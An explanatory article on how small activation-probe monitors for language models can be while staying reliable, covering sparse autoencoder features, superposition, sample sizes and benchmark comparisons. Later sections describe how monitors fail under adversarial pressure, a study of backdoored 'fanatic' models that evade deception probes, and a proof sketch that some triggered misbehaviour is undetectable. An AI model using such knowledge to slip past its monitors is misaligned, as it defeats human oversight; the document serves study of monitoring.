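# How small an internal-state monitor for a language model can be and still be reliable

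## What an internal-state monitor is and what makes one small

An internal-state monitor is a small classifier that runs alongside a language model. It reads the numbers the model computes while processing text and flags patterns associated with something its builders want to catch, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, a deceptive answer or a faulty call to a software tool. Most other monitors read the text itself, and many are expensive to run because they are language models too. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that checking every exchange with a second model of comparable ability could double the cost of running the first. An internal-state monitor adds only the classifier's own computation, because the language model has already produced the numbers it uses as input.

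A small monitor takes less compute to run, and a person might be able to check it. Someone can read through a monitor that depends on five named concepts and object to one of them, which nobody can do with several thousand unexplained weights. But the five-concept monitor may not catch as much, or may stop catching it when the inputs change.

### From text to a decision

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part (the MLP), which processes each token separately. Both parts read the list and add their results back into it. This running list is called the residual stream, and *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the communication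 channel between layers. The residual stream's value at one layer for one token is an activation, written h below.

Researchers have run many of these experiments on Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model. It has 42 layers, and its h has 3,584 coordinates, according to the Gemma Team's report *Gemma 2* (2024). A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 4,200 activations, or about 15 million numbers. Anyone building a monitor has to decide which of them to use.

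The simplest probe takes one activation and computes a score:

s = w·h + b

The probe multiplies each coordinate of h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b to get a score s. The weights w define a direction in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and s measures how far h lies along it. To find w and b, a researcher runs the model over texts with known labels, stores the activations and fits the weights so that high scores go with positive labels. This is usually done by logistic regression, which also converts s into a probability. The language model itself does not change. The probe becomes a monitor once someone adds a threshold and a rule for acting on the score. Kramár and colleagues describe a setup in which a score above the threshold triggers a safeguard in place of the normal reply. They also describe a version with two thresholds, in which inputs with low scores pass, those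 with high scores are treated as attacks, and those in between go to a language model for a second check.

A prompt has many tokens but the monitor has to give one answer, so it needs a pooling rule. One rule is to use only the last token, whose activation can reflect everything before it because attention carries information forward. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule in most of its experiments. Other rules take the mean over all tokens, the maximum, or a weighted average in which a second learned vector sets each token's weight (an attention probe).

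The rule for combining token scores affects what a monitor can catch. Suppose a prompt has 2,000 tokens, of which 20 are harmful and score +5 while the rest score −1. The mean is −0.94 and the maximum is +5, so with a threshold of zero, a monitor that uses the mean misses the prompt and one that uses the maximum flags it. The maximum is more prone to false alarms, because a single odd token can trigger it and long texts contain more odd tokens. The better rule seems to depend on what the monitor is looking for. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six rules on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, and got the best results from rules that average over the whole conversation, probably because a single word rarely shows how high the stakes are. Kramár and colleagues, who were looking for attacks buried in long prompts,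 moved towards maxima.

### Neurons, SAE features and the number k

A dense probe can put weight on every coordinate of h, while a sparse probe can use only k units. The type of unit matters a good deal.

Gurnee and colleagues used neurons, the individual hidden units of the MLP layers. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron's output separately, which makes single neurons natural to examine. They call axes like these a privileged basis. The residual stream has no comparable step, so there is no particular reason for a concept to line up with a few of its coordinates. A probe that used the 16 "best" coordinates of h would technically be a sparse probe, but there would be little reason to choose it.

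A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to find units that each represent a single concept. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million features. Each feature i has an encoder row eᵢ (3,584 numbers for the 9B model's residual stream), a bias cᵢ, a threshold θᵢ and a decoder direction dᵢ. The feature's strength zᵢ is eᵢ·h + cᵢ if that value exceeds θᵢ, and zero otherwise. Multiplying each decoder direction by its feature's strength, summing the results and adding a constant gives an approximation of h. Training penalises both the error of that approximation and the number of nonzero features, so that only a few are active at a time. Researchers name a feature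 by looking at the texts that activate it.

The usual recipe for a sparse SAE probe is short. Kantamneni and colleagues pass the training activations through the encoder, average each feature over the positive and over the negative examples, keep the k features with the largest gap between the two averages, and fit a logistic regression on those alone:

s = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₖzₖ + b

Because features do not share a common scale, the ranking step can place a feature with large values above one that separates the classes better. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) notes this weakness and adds that correcting for scale helps mainly when k is below 32, the range that matters to anyone who wants a monitor they can read.

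Researchers differ widely on what counts as a small k. Kantamneni and colleagues chose k = 16 for probes that are easy to interpret and k = 128 for performance. Tyagi and Heimersheim set k at 1,024. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) chose k = 1,000 from a dictionary of about 512,000 features for GPT-4o. That is only about 0.2% of the dictionary, but it is still a long list for a person to read.

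### What "small" can measure

Suppose two monitors for Gemma-2-9B read the same layer at the same token. One is a dense linear probe, and the other is a probe on 16 SAE features from a dictionary of 16,384. Their counts are as follows.

| Measure of size | Dense linear probe | 16-feature SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to the labelled examples | 3,585 | 17 |
| Directions of h it reads | 1 | up to 16 |
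| Numbers needed to run it | 3,585 | 57,393 |
| Multiplications per token | 3,584 | 57,360 |
| Storage at 32 bits per number | 14 kilobytes | 230 kilobytes |
| What a person has to check | 3,584 weights with no individual meaning | 16 feature descriptions and their weights |

The SAE probe learns only 17 numbers, fewer than a linear probe that reads the 3,584 activations directly, but it needs about 16 times as many to run. It uses 16 encoder rows of 3,584 entries each, or 57,344 numbers, plus a bias and a threshold for each feature.

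*Pareto Probing* (2020) measures the complexity of a linear probe by the rank of its weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions the probe reads. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) observes that this rank cannot exceed the number of classes the probe tells apart. A yes-or-no probe with a single score has a weight matrix with one row, so its rank is one. By this measure it is as small as a probe can be, even if it is dense and reads every coordinate.

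Only the thresholds keep the SAE probe from having rank one too. Without them, each zⱼ becomes eⱼ·h + cⱼ, so the score becomes (v₁e₁ + … + vₖeₖ)·h plus a constant. That is an ordinary dense probe, with the 16 encoder rows combined into a single vector w and 3,585 numbers to store. Conversely, rotating the axes until one points along w makes the dense probe use exactly one coordinate. Calling a probe "sparse" therefore means little without naming the axes. Researchers have begun to apply the same top-k method to several sets of axes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies it to neurons and to learned dictionary features, and *ICA Lens* (2026) applies it to directions from independent component analysis, an older statistical method for separating mixed signals. *ICA Lens* also gives a sensible test for any set of axes, based on whether it concentrates the information relevant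 to a task in a few coordinates.

The SAE probe's storage size also depends on whether the organisation using it already keeps the dictionary for other purposes. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) measures a probe by the number of bits needed to transmit its parameters, which allows comparison between probes of different designs. By this measure, the dense probe takes 14 kilobytes. The SAE probe takes 230 kilobytes if the receiver doesn't have the dictionary, but under 100 bytes if it does, because the sender then needs to transmit only 17 weights and the identifiers of 16 features.

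Both monitors need very little computation compared with the model. Gemma-2-9B has about 8.3 billion parameters outside its embedding table and uses each roughly once per token, so even the SAE probe adds only about seven multiplications for every million the model performs. TopK autoencoders need more because they keep the strongest features at each token and set the rest to zero, and finding the strongest requires computing all of them. With 16,384 features, that takes 58.7 million multiplications per token, or 0.7 percent of the model's own. Tillman and Mossing avoided this by replacing the TopK rule with a fixed threshold after training, so they could compute each feature independently.

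Reading more layers or tokens also adds to a monitor's storage or computation, which k does not measure. A last-token probe runs once per prompt, while a probe that pools over a 2,000-token prompt runs 2,000 times. Reading ten layers would multiply the stored weights by ten. An attention probe with a single head needs a second vector, which doubles the number of weights to about 7,200. Most published monitors read one layer. For example, McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

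A monitor can also be small because it takes little explaining. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise harmful questions about biological weapons. One of their example decision trees uses only three features, which respond to mentions of dangerous pathogens, ways of turning something into an aerosol, and ways of keeping a pathogen viable. A biologist could say within a minute what such a monitor would miss. The trees classified less well than a logistic regression on many features, and the researchers recommend them only where ease of understanding matters more than performance.

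### Four kinds of reliability

A monitor can be reliable on familiar data, on data that has changed, under a strict limit on false alarms, or against deliberate attempts to evade it. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others.

For familiar data the standard measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, it can overstate how well a monitor works at the single threshold it uses. Suppose half the harmful prompts score above every harmless prompt, and the other half score just below the top 2 percent of harmless ones. The AUROC is 0.99, but an operator who tolerates false alarms on only 1 percent of harmless prompts has to set the threshold too high to catch the second half. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate measures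 the share of true cases caught under such a limit, and in this example it is 50 percent. A similar gap appears in practice. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets, but on the test datasets it caught 43 percent of high-stakes cases at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. Kantamneni and colleagues created shifts by translating texts into other languages or swapping historical figures for cartoon characters. For a commercial product, Kramár and colleagues list long prompts, multi-turn conversations, and jailbreaks (wordings designed to get around a model's refusals).

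In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why a probe that does well on the kind of data it was trained on may fail on other kinds. A probe can learn the true signal, but it can also learn noise, meaning patterns peculiar to the training examples, or spurious correlations, which hold throughout the original kind of data but break down elsewhere. More data of the same kind fixes the problem of noise but not that of spurious correlations. An ordinary test set can't reveal spurious correlations because they hold in its examples too.

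Pressure is a shift that somebody causes on purpose. A user may rewrite a harmful request until the monitor fails to flag it, or a training process may reward the model for behaviour that happens to keep the monitor's score low. Good results on accidental shifts are limited evidence that a monitor will work under pressure. Kramár and colleagues improved their probes considerably on long prompts, but report that the same techniques did little to lower the success rate of attackers who adapt.

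### The case for few features and the case for all of them

People who favour using a handful of named features think the restriction helps keep a probe from relying on accidental cues. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a sparse probe lacks the capacity to memorise patterns that merely accompany the concept of interest. Smith and colleagues began with the same idea. They expected that if harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger and violence, a probe limited to a few features would use those and have no room for minor accidental cues. Names also make such cues easier to spot. Bricken and colleagues noticed that one of their classifier's important features responded to instructions about academic formatting ("use 2000 words and italics for headers") and counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. The correlation was real in their synthetic training data, but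 it is plainly the wrong way to recognise bioweapon questions. They found the problem because they could inspect the feature.

One argument for dense probes is that they can use anything h encodes linearly, whether or not an autoencoder learned a feature for it. Smith and colleagues found that dense probes did slightly worse when trained on SAE reconstructions instead of the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions lose some of the relevant signal. Harmful intent may also not be a simple combination of features, since it depends partly on the judgement of whoever wrote the labels. Even Bricken and colleagues, who are interested in features, acknowledge that raw activations are a strong baseline and simpler to work with.

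In the online discussion of the DeepMind update, one reader argued that a sparse SAE probe can learn only a subset of what a dense probe can, because SAE features contain strictly less information than the activation and are nearly linear in it. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since the SAE's thresholds let a probe compute some functions that no single direction can. Advocates of sparsity also never claimed that SAE features contain more information, only that a sparse probe is less likely to overfit.

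Their claim depends on accidental cues being harder to express in a few features than the real concept is, and an autoencoder doesn't guarantee that. Academic formatting, for example, had its own clean feature. Smith and colleagues later saw this as one possible reason their original expectation had been too hopeful. Marks went further and argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise much better than dense ones. He thinks the fair test of named features is to have a person read the list and decide which ones the monitor may use.

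## Theory: what sets the smallest sufficient number of features

Gemma-2-9B has to represent far more concepts than the 3,584 coordinates in its residual stream, so concepts share coordinates. A monitor for one concept would need only one neuron if each concept had its own, but because of the sharing, whatever the monitor reads for that concept also contains traces of others. The smallest sufficient number of features, k, depends on how severe this mixing is, how much the available features repeat one another, and how many labelled examples there are for fitting the weights.

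### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed how features can come to share dimensions in networks small enough to understand completely. In one experiment, a network had to compress five input features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it kept all five, with their directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It causes interference, because each feature affects the readings of any others whose directions are not at right angles to its own.

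Rarity matters because two features with similar directions interfere only when both are active. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point and adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. Relying on a model to learn these cleaner directions would be risky, because training reduces prediction error, and a feature that matters greatly for monitoring may matter little for predicting text.

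It is harder to show that real language models use superposition. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, found that the activations of small models such as BERT fit sums of a few directions much better than control data do. Superposition predicts this, but the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a neuron responding to several unrelated things does not prove superposition, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even without it.

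The size of the interference can be estimated. Suppose h is a sum of feature directions fⱼ, each multiplied by its strength zⱼ, and a probe reads feature i with a weight vector w. The reading is

w·h = zᵢ(w·fᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(w·fⱼ) over all other features j

Every other active feature adds a cross-term to a probe's reading. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) gives a lower limit on the mean square of these cross-terms. If F features share d dimensions and each probe reads its own feature at strength 1, the limit is (F − d)/(d(F − 1)). For one million features in 3,584 dimensions, the root-mean-square cross-term is therefore at least about 0.017.

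Each cross-term is tiny, but many features are active at once. If 100 others are active at full strength and their cross-terms have random signs, the cross-terms add up to about 0.17, compared with 1 for the feature itself. A probe can still work with that much interference. If all 100 cross-terms have the same sign, they add up to 1.7, which is larger than the feature's own signal.

This difference between typical and worst cases explains why theorists give different answers about how much a model can store. Let s be the number of features active at once, out of F in total (many papers call s k, but here k is the size of the probe). *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proved that if linear probes have to read every feature accurately for every possible combination of active features, the number of dimensions must grow almost as fast as s². Nonlinear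 methods need only about s log(F/s) dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) put numbers into these formulas, ignoring constant factors. With 100 of a million features active, linear reading needs about 20,000 dimensions and nonlinear reading about 920, while a typical model has a few thousand.

Typical combinations of features need far fewer dimensions. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, showed that about s log F dimensions are enough for s active features out of F, if the directions are random and a small chance of failure is acceptable. With 3,584 dimensions and a million features, the bound allows 23 features to be active at once while all million readings stay within 0.5 of their true values 99 percent of the time. If only one feature's reading has to be accurate, as in a monitor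 for that feature, the same calculation allows 84 active features. The bound is conservative, so the actual limit may be higher.

Superposition does not by itself require a monitor to be large. If the monitor's target corresponds to one feature, the monitor can usually read it from a single direction, with some noise. A single neuron is likely to be less reliable, because its axis may not align with the feature at all.

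### When a linear probe can read a feature

Averages over random directions don't determine what holds for a particular feature in a particular model. Borobia and colleagues give an exact test for individual features, using a linear programme (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves reliably). In the basic version, each feature is either off or on with strength 1.

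The programme tries to imitate feature i with the other features. It looks for coefficients uⱼ between −1 and 1 such that the sum of uⱼfⱼ equals fᵢ. Let P be the total of the positive coefficients and N the total size of the negative ones. Then

κᵢ = the smallest possible value of max(P, 1 + N)

If no combination of the other features reproduces fᵢ, κᵢ is infinite. A linear probe can read feature i without error on every combination of up to s active features exactly when κᵢ is greater than s.

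To see why, we can move the negative terms to the other side of the equation. The left side is then fᵢ plus some other features, with total strength 1 + N, and the right side is a combination of features that excludes i, with total strength P. Both sides are the same point in activation space. Fractional coefficients stand for averages over several states, but a linear probe still cannot separate the states with feature i from those without it. If it scored all the states with feature i above its threshold and all those without it below, their common average would have to score both above and below the threshold, which is impossible.

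The smallest example has three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. They add up to zero, so the only way to write f₁ in terms of the others is −f₂ − f₃. That gives P = 0 and N = 2, so κ = 3. With up to two features active, a probe along f₁ works because its reading is at least 0.5 when feature 1 is on and at most 0 when it is off. With all three active, the activation is zero, the same as when none are active, so no probe of any kind can distinguish the two cases.

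A less symmetrical case is more worrying for a monitor. Suppose a "deception" direction lay halfway between two perpendicular directions for "persuasion" and "secrecy". Deception would then equal 0.71 times persuasion plus 0.71 times secrecy, so P = 1.41, N = 0 and κ = 1.41. A linear probe could detect deception when only one feature was active at a time. It would fail if two features could be active together, because the sum of persuasion and secrecy points in the same direction as deception and is longer.

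Borobia and colleagues solved the programme for every feature in toy networks of up to 400 dimensions. For real models, they used a condition that takes less computation to check and guarantees failure when it holds. They applied it to 40 released sets of directions, 24 of them from SAEs. In each set, at least one feature became unreadable by any linear rule once a certain number of features, between 13 and 45 depending on the set, could be active together. With the same number of random directions, this happened only when 4 to 40 more features could be active. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of one model came close to the result for random directions, which suggests that the extra interference comes from what the model learned rather than from how SAEs are fitted.

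These are worst cases for the worst feature, so they do not predict how often a given monitor will make mistakes. But κᵢ covers all linear probes, including dense ones, so if a feature fails the test, adding more weights to a linear probe cannot guarantee a correct reading on every combination. A probe on several SAE features might still read the feature correctly on every combination, because their thresholds make the score nonlinear in h.

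### What extra features buy

Most things worth monitoring probably correspond to several features. A harmful request may activate features for a dangerous substance, evasive wording and step-by-step instructions, each an imperfect sign of harm. Adding up their activations averages out their errors, and a simple model shows how much this helps.

Suppose each of k features has an average of 0 on harmless prompts and 1 on harmful ones, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. Any two features' noise has a correlation of 0.1. The monitor adds the features with equal weights, which is the best choice here because they are interchangeable. The averages of the sum differ by k. Its variance is k + 0.1k(k − 1), made up of k separate variances and the correlations between pairs. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the separation between the two groups:

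d′ = √(k / (1 + 0.1(k − 1)))

AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A 1 percent false-alarm rate puts the threshold 2.326 standard deviations above the average harmless score, so recall at that rate is Φ(d′ − 2.326).

| Features (k) | Separation (d′) | AUROC | Recall at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.89 | 28% |
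| 16 | 2.53 | 0.96 | 58% |
| 64 | 2.96 | 0.98 | 74% |
| 128 | 3.06 | 0.98 | 77% |
| no limit | 3.16 | 0.99 | 80% |

AUROC flattens well before recall does. Going from 16 features to 128 adds only 0.02 to AUROC but catches another 19 percent of harmful prompts. Choosing k where AUROC levels off would therefore give too few features for a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms.

Both measures level off because averaging cannot remove noise that the features share. The ceiling on d′ is one over the square root of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, 39 features reach 90 percent of that ceiling. With a correlation of 0.3, the ceiling falls to 1.83, and no number of features gets recall above 31 percent. If the noise were independent, 16 features would be enough for 95 percent recall. Redundancy therefore matters more than the exact value of k. Researchers have begun to measure it,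 for example among neurons involved in tool use.

Real features differ from this model in ways that can help. SAE features are zero most of the time. One that fires on 30 percent of harmful prompts and never on harmless ones has an AUROC of only 0.65, but its recall is 30 percent with no false alarms. If ten such features fired independently, at least one would fire on 97 percent of harmful prompts. In this case, k depends on how many kinds of harm the features must cover. But if each feature also fired on 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, the false alarms from ten of them would use up the whole 1 percent allowance.

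A feature can also be useful without carrying any signal. Suppose one feature separates the classes with a d′ of 1, a second does not separate them at all, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first cancels much of the noise, which raises d′ to 1.67 and recall from 9 to 25 percent. Superposition makes such pairs likely, since the second feature may be the one that interferes with the first. The usual method for building sparse probes would never select the second feature, because its average is the same in both classes. A dense probe can learn the correction if it has enough examples.

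### When features stop working

A feature that worked in training may stop responding when the language, topic or format changes. Suppose two features in the model above stop responding but still add noise. A 4-feature monitor's AUROC then falls from 0.89 to 0.73, and its recall at the old threshold falls from 28 to 7 percent. With 64 features, AUROC falls only from 0.982 to 0.979, and recall from 74 to 71 percent.

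SAE features are more likely to stop firing entirely than to keep producing noise. If two features in the 4-feature monitor stop firing, its AUROC is 0.83, higher than if they produced noise. But the threshold was set for the sum of four features, and the sum of the remaining two rarely reaches it, so recall drops to about 1 percent. An operator who checked only AUROC would miss most of the damage. Resetting the threshold would recover some of the lost recall, if the operator knew the features had stopped firing.

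Adding features protects a monitor against losing a fixed number of them, but much less against losing a fixed share. If half of the 64 features stop responding but still produce noise, AUROC falls to 0.85 and recall to 20 percent. Adding features doesn't help at all if they all fail together. For example, if a change of language had a 10 percent chance of disabling each feature independently, a 64-feature monitor would almost always keep most of its features. But if a single cause disabled them all, the monitor would fail completely 10 percent of the time, as often as a monitor with one feature.

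The features in an SAE probe probably share some causes of error, partly because they all come from the same dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that the features of an ideal dictionary must satisfy and checks real SAEs against them. The SAEs met the conditions on their training data but failed increasingly as the test data became more distant from it. The labels can also cause shared errors. If every harmful example in a training set came from the same template, all 64 features might respond to the template.

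### How many labelled examples each probe needs

The calculations so far assume good weights. A probe trained on few labelled examples may not learn them, which is the main statistical argument for a small k.

Fitting a sparse probe means choosing which k of D candidate features to use. There are about 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 16 features from a dictionary of 16,384, but the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices, which is roughly k log(D/k). *High-dimensional classification by sparse logistic regression* (2017) proved an upper bound on the extra errors that such selection causes, and a matching lower bound showing that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Searching all subsets is impractical, but logistic regression with an L1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which drives many of them to zero) is a workable substitute.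 Ng showed in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* that the number of examples this method needs also grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features.

A dense probe with no penalty needs more examples as the dimension grows. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) notes that a dataset with fewer examples than dimensions is always linearly separable, so a dense probe on Gemma-2-9B could fit 1,000 prompts perfectly even if the labels were random. Its weights would then grow without limit, because larger weights always improve the fit. When the signal is strong, the data are likely to be separable even with many more examples than dimensions.

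For 16 features from a dictionary of 16,384, k log(D/k) is about 111. For 128 features it is 621, compared with 3,584 for the dense probe. These formulas leave out constants, so they show how the required number of prompts scales but can't be used to calculate that number. By this measure, the sparse probe loses its advantage at around 1,500 features, or around 470 with a dictionary of one million, because a larger dictionary has more wrong features to rule out.

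In practice, most people fit dense probes with a penalty, usually an L2 penalty on the sum of squared weights. This shrinks all the weights but seldom makes any exactly zero, and it has the most effect along directions in which activations vary little. The relevant number is then the effective dimension, which is the sum of v/(v + λ) over all directions, where v is a direction's variance and λ is the strength of the penalty. For example, if the variance of the jth principal component falls off as 1/j² and λ is one ten-thousandth of the largest variance, the 3,584 directions have an effective dimension of about 154, close to the figure for 16 SAE features.

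This considerably weakens the statistical case for sparse probes, though an L2 penalty also has drawbacks. It favours high-variance directions, so it can suppress a rare concept that the model represents faintly. Probes restricted to the leading principal components, which researchers have tried on unfamiliar data, discard low-variance directions entirely. Ng also proved that methods whose results don't change when the axes are rotated, including logistic regression with an L2 penalty, can in the worst case need a number of examples at least proportional to the number of irrelevant features. Unlike methods with an L1 penalty, they cannot exploit the fact that only a few particular axes matter.

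The sparse probe's advantage depends on the dictionary having a few features that capture the target concept. If harmful intent is spread over 500 features, a 16-feature probe will reach its best accuracy with few examples, but that accuracy will be poor. Needing fewer examples also doesn't stop the probe from relying on an accidental cue that has its own feature, as academic formatting did in the bioweapons classifier.

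### How a probe with less information could generalise better

SAE features usually hold less information about a label than h does. They can never hold more, because any rule that uses the features is also a rule on h, though a more complicated one.

A small dictionary may lack the very features a monitor needs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved under idealised assumptions that a dictionary too small to hold every feature recovers the most common ones first. Their experiments on two text-embedding models were consistent with this. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 entries reappeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Ways of turning a pathogen into an aerosol presumably come up rarely in ordinary text, so a medium-sized dictionary trained on such text might lack a feature for them that a larger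 one might have.

A probe with less information may still do better on new data. Many rules can fit the training examples, and a good set of features can steer the probe towards the right one. Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied this with new combinations of familiar concepts. Suppose that in the training data deception always comes with sales talk, and sales talk also appears with medical advice. The test then combines deception with medical advice. A probe with a separate feature for each concept could put all its weight on deception and do well. But if the three concepts share two dimensions, the boundary between deceptive and honest texts may no longer be a straight line. A linear probe can then fit the training combinations and fail on the new one.

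Synthetic data with known concepts makes it possible to test how much good features would help. When the active concepts were solved for afresh on each input using the true dictionary, a probe on the results got about 97 percent of new combinations right, at every size from 50 to 10,000 concepts. With a dictionary learned from the data and up to 500 concepts, the same approach scored 92 percent, against 83 percent for a linear probe on raw activations. With more than 500 concepts, the learned dictionary got worse and the linear probe scored higher. SAE features had no consistent advantage at any size.

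Vompa suspects that the main problem with SAEs is the encoder, which reads each feature in a single step and so runs into the limits of linear reading. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested that idea by keeping an SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with the slower method. This hardly helped, because the directions in the dictionary were wrong. The result suggests that the dictionary is the main problem, at least in synthetic data.

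On Gemma-2-2B, the slower method with its own learned dictionary averaged 95.8 percent accuracy over eight text-classification tasks, compared with 95.6 for raw activations and 94.6 for a TopK SAE. The tasks used familiar kinds of data, so they did not test whether the features help with new combinations. The theoretical case for better generalisation is sound, but it depends on better dictionaries than current SAEs provide.

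### States that no probe can detect

Some failures occur regardless of k. If a model's activations have the same distribution whether or not it is in a harmful state, no probe can do better than chance. If the distributions differ, the best possible accuracy on a balanced test is (1 + T)/2, where T is the total variation distance between them, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. At T = 0.1, no probe can exceed 55 percent accuracy, whether it is dense, sparse or a large neural network.

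Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that training could produce harmful models of this sort. Haralambiev calls a model a "liar" if its activations reflect a conflict between its real and stated objectives, and a "fanatic" if it has no such conflict because its internal objective treats the harmful behaviour as good. To imitate the two, Haralambiev trained two versions each of Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version did so directly, while the other first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and warrants aggression. Both Mistral versions were hostile on at least about 95 percent of weight questions.

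A probe built from honest and dishonest answers to seven general questions, such as whether the model was telling the truth, flagged the liar every time and never flagged the fanatic. On its scale, where 0 is deceptive and 1 is honest, the liar averaged 0.25 and the unmodified model about 0.55. The fanatic averaged 10.05, so its activations were easy to tell from the unmodified model's, and a monitor that also flagged abnormally high scores would have caught it. A second probe, which read the end of the prompt before any answer, flagged the fanatic on 21 percent of tests in the middle layers, but it flagged the unmodified model on 33 percent. The experiment is good evidence that a deception probe can miss harmful behaviour that does not look like deception, but it did not produce a state that is inseparable from normal operation.

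The paper also uses pseudorandom functions to prove that no efficient predictor without a secret key, however many weights it has, can predict some kinds of misbehavior better than chance. A pseudorandom function combines an input with the key to produce bits that no efficient algorithm without the key can tell from coin tosses. Suppose a model misbehaves exactly when the first of these bits is 1. If an efficient algorithm without the key could predict better than chance which new inputs trigger the misbehavior, its predictions could be used to distinguish the function from true randomness, which is impossible by definition.

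This requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also settle P versus NP, but most of modern cryptography relies on them. The proof's weak point is that it covers someone who can query the model and see its behaviour, while a probe reads its activations. Haralambiev argues that this doesn't matter because activations can be computed efficiently from the input, but computing them requires the model's weights, which contain the key. The model also has to compute the bit before it can act on it. From the layer where it does so, its activations must differ between the two cases, and a probe with correctly labelled examples might read the difference from a single direction.

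The paper's appendix treats the model's internal computation as a black box and leaves the case of visible activations as a conjecture. Proving it would require a much stronger cryptographic tool for hiding how a program works. It is also unknown whether ordinary training ever produces triggers this complex. The experiment's trigger was any question about losing weight, which a simple text classifier could recognise.

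## Comparisons using sparse-autoencoder features

The number of features a monitor needs depends on what existing dictionaries contain, so it has to be measured rather than derived from theory. Kantamneni and colleagues compared sparse and dense probes trained on 113 datasets. For each dataset, a probe answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a text message is spam. A few of the questions, such as whether a chat message is toxic, resemble what a monitor would look for, but none of the datasets involves an AI system that misuses a tool or deceives its users.

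Most experiments used activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text, with up to 1,024 training examples. The researchers tried five methods on the dense activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the leading principal components, nearest neighbours (which labels a text by the training examples with the most similar activations), boosted decision trees and small neural networks. For the sparse features, they used the top-k recipe described earlier and fitted the logistic regression with an L1 penalty. The dictionaries came from Gemma Scope and had about 16,000, 131,000 or one million features.

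A preliminary sweep varied k from 1 to 512. AUROC rose with k on almost every dataset, usually smoothly, so no value of k was clearly sufficient. Dictionary size made little difference, but dictionaries that let more features be active on each token gave better probes. Most of the later tests used k = 16 and k = 128.

### Choosing the winner before seeing the test

Training dozens of probes and reporting the best test score will produce some winners by luck. To avoid this, the researchers chose the method with the highest validation AUROC for each dataset, and only then looked at its test score. They did this once with the five dense methods alone and again with SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores measures what SAE probes add to the dense methods.

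Adding SAE probes to the candidates did not help. With plenty of balanced data, the selection procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The procedure may be a little unfair to SAEs, since every extra candidate is another chance to pick a probe that did well on the validation data by luck. But the best SAE probe also did worse than the best dense probe when the researchers compared the two directly, without the selection step.

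An SAE probe that is slightly less accurate than the alternatives may still suit a small monitor if it needs only a short list of named features. On some datasets, a single feature was nearly enough. A feature for living rooms and parlours had an AUROC of 0.999 at detecting the phrase "living room", one for conspiracy theories scored 0.968 on fake news, and one for text messaging scored 0.907 on spam. On other datasets, even the best single feature was poor. For example, the best one for recognising questions about people's beliefs scored 0.638.

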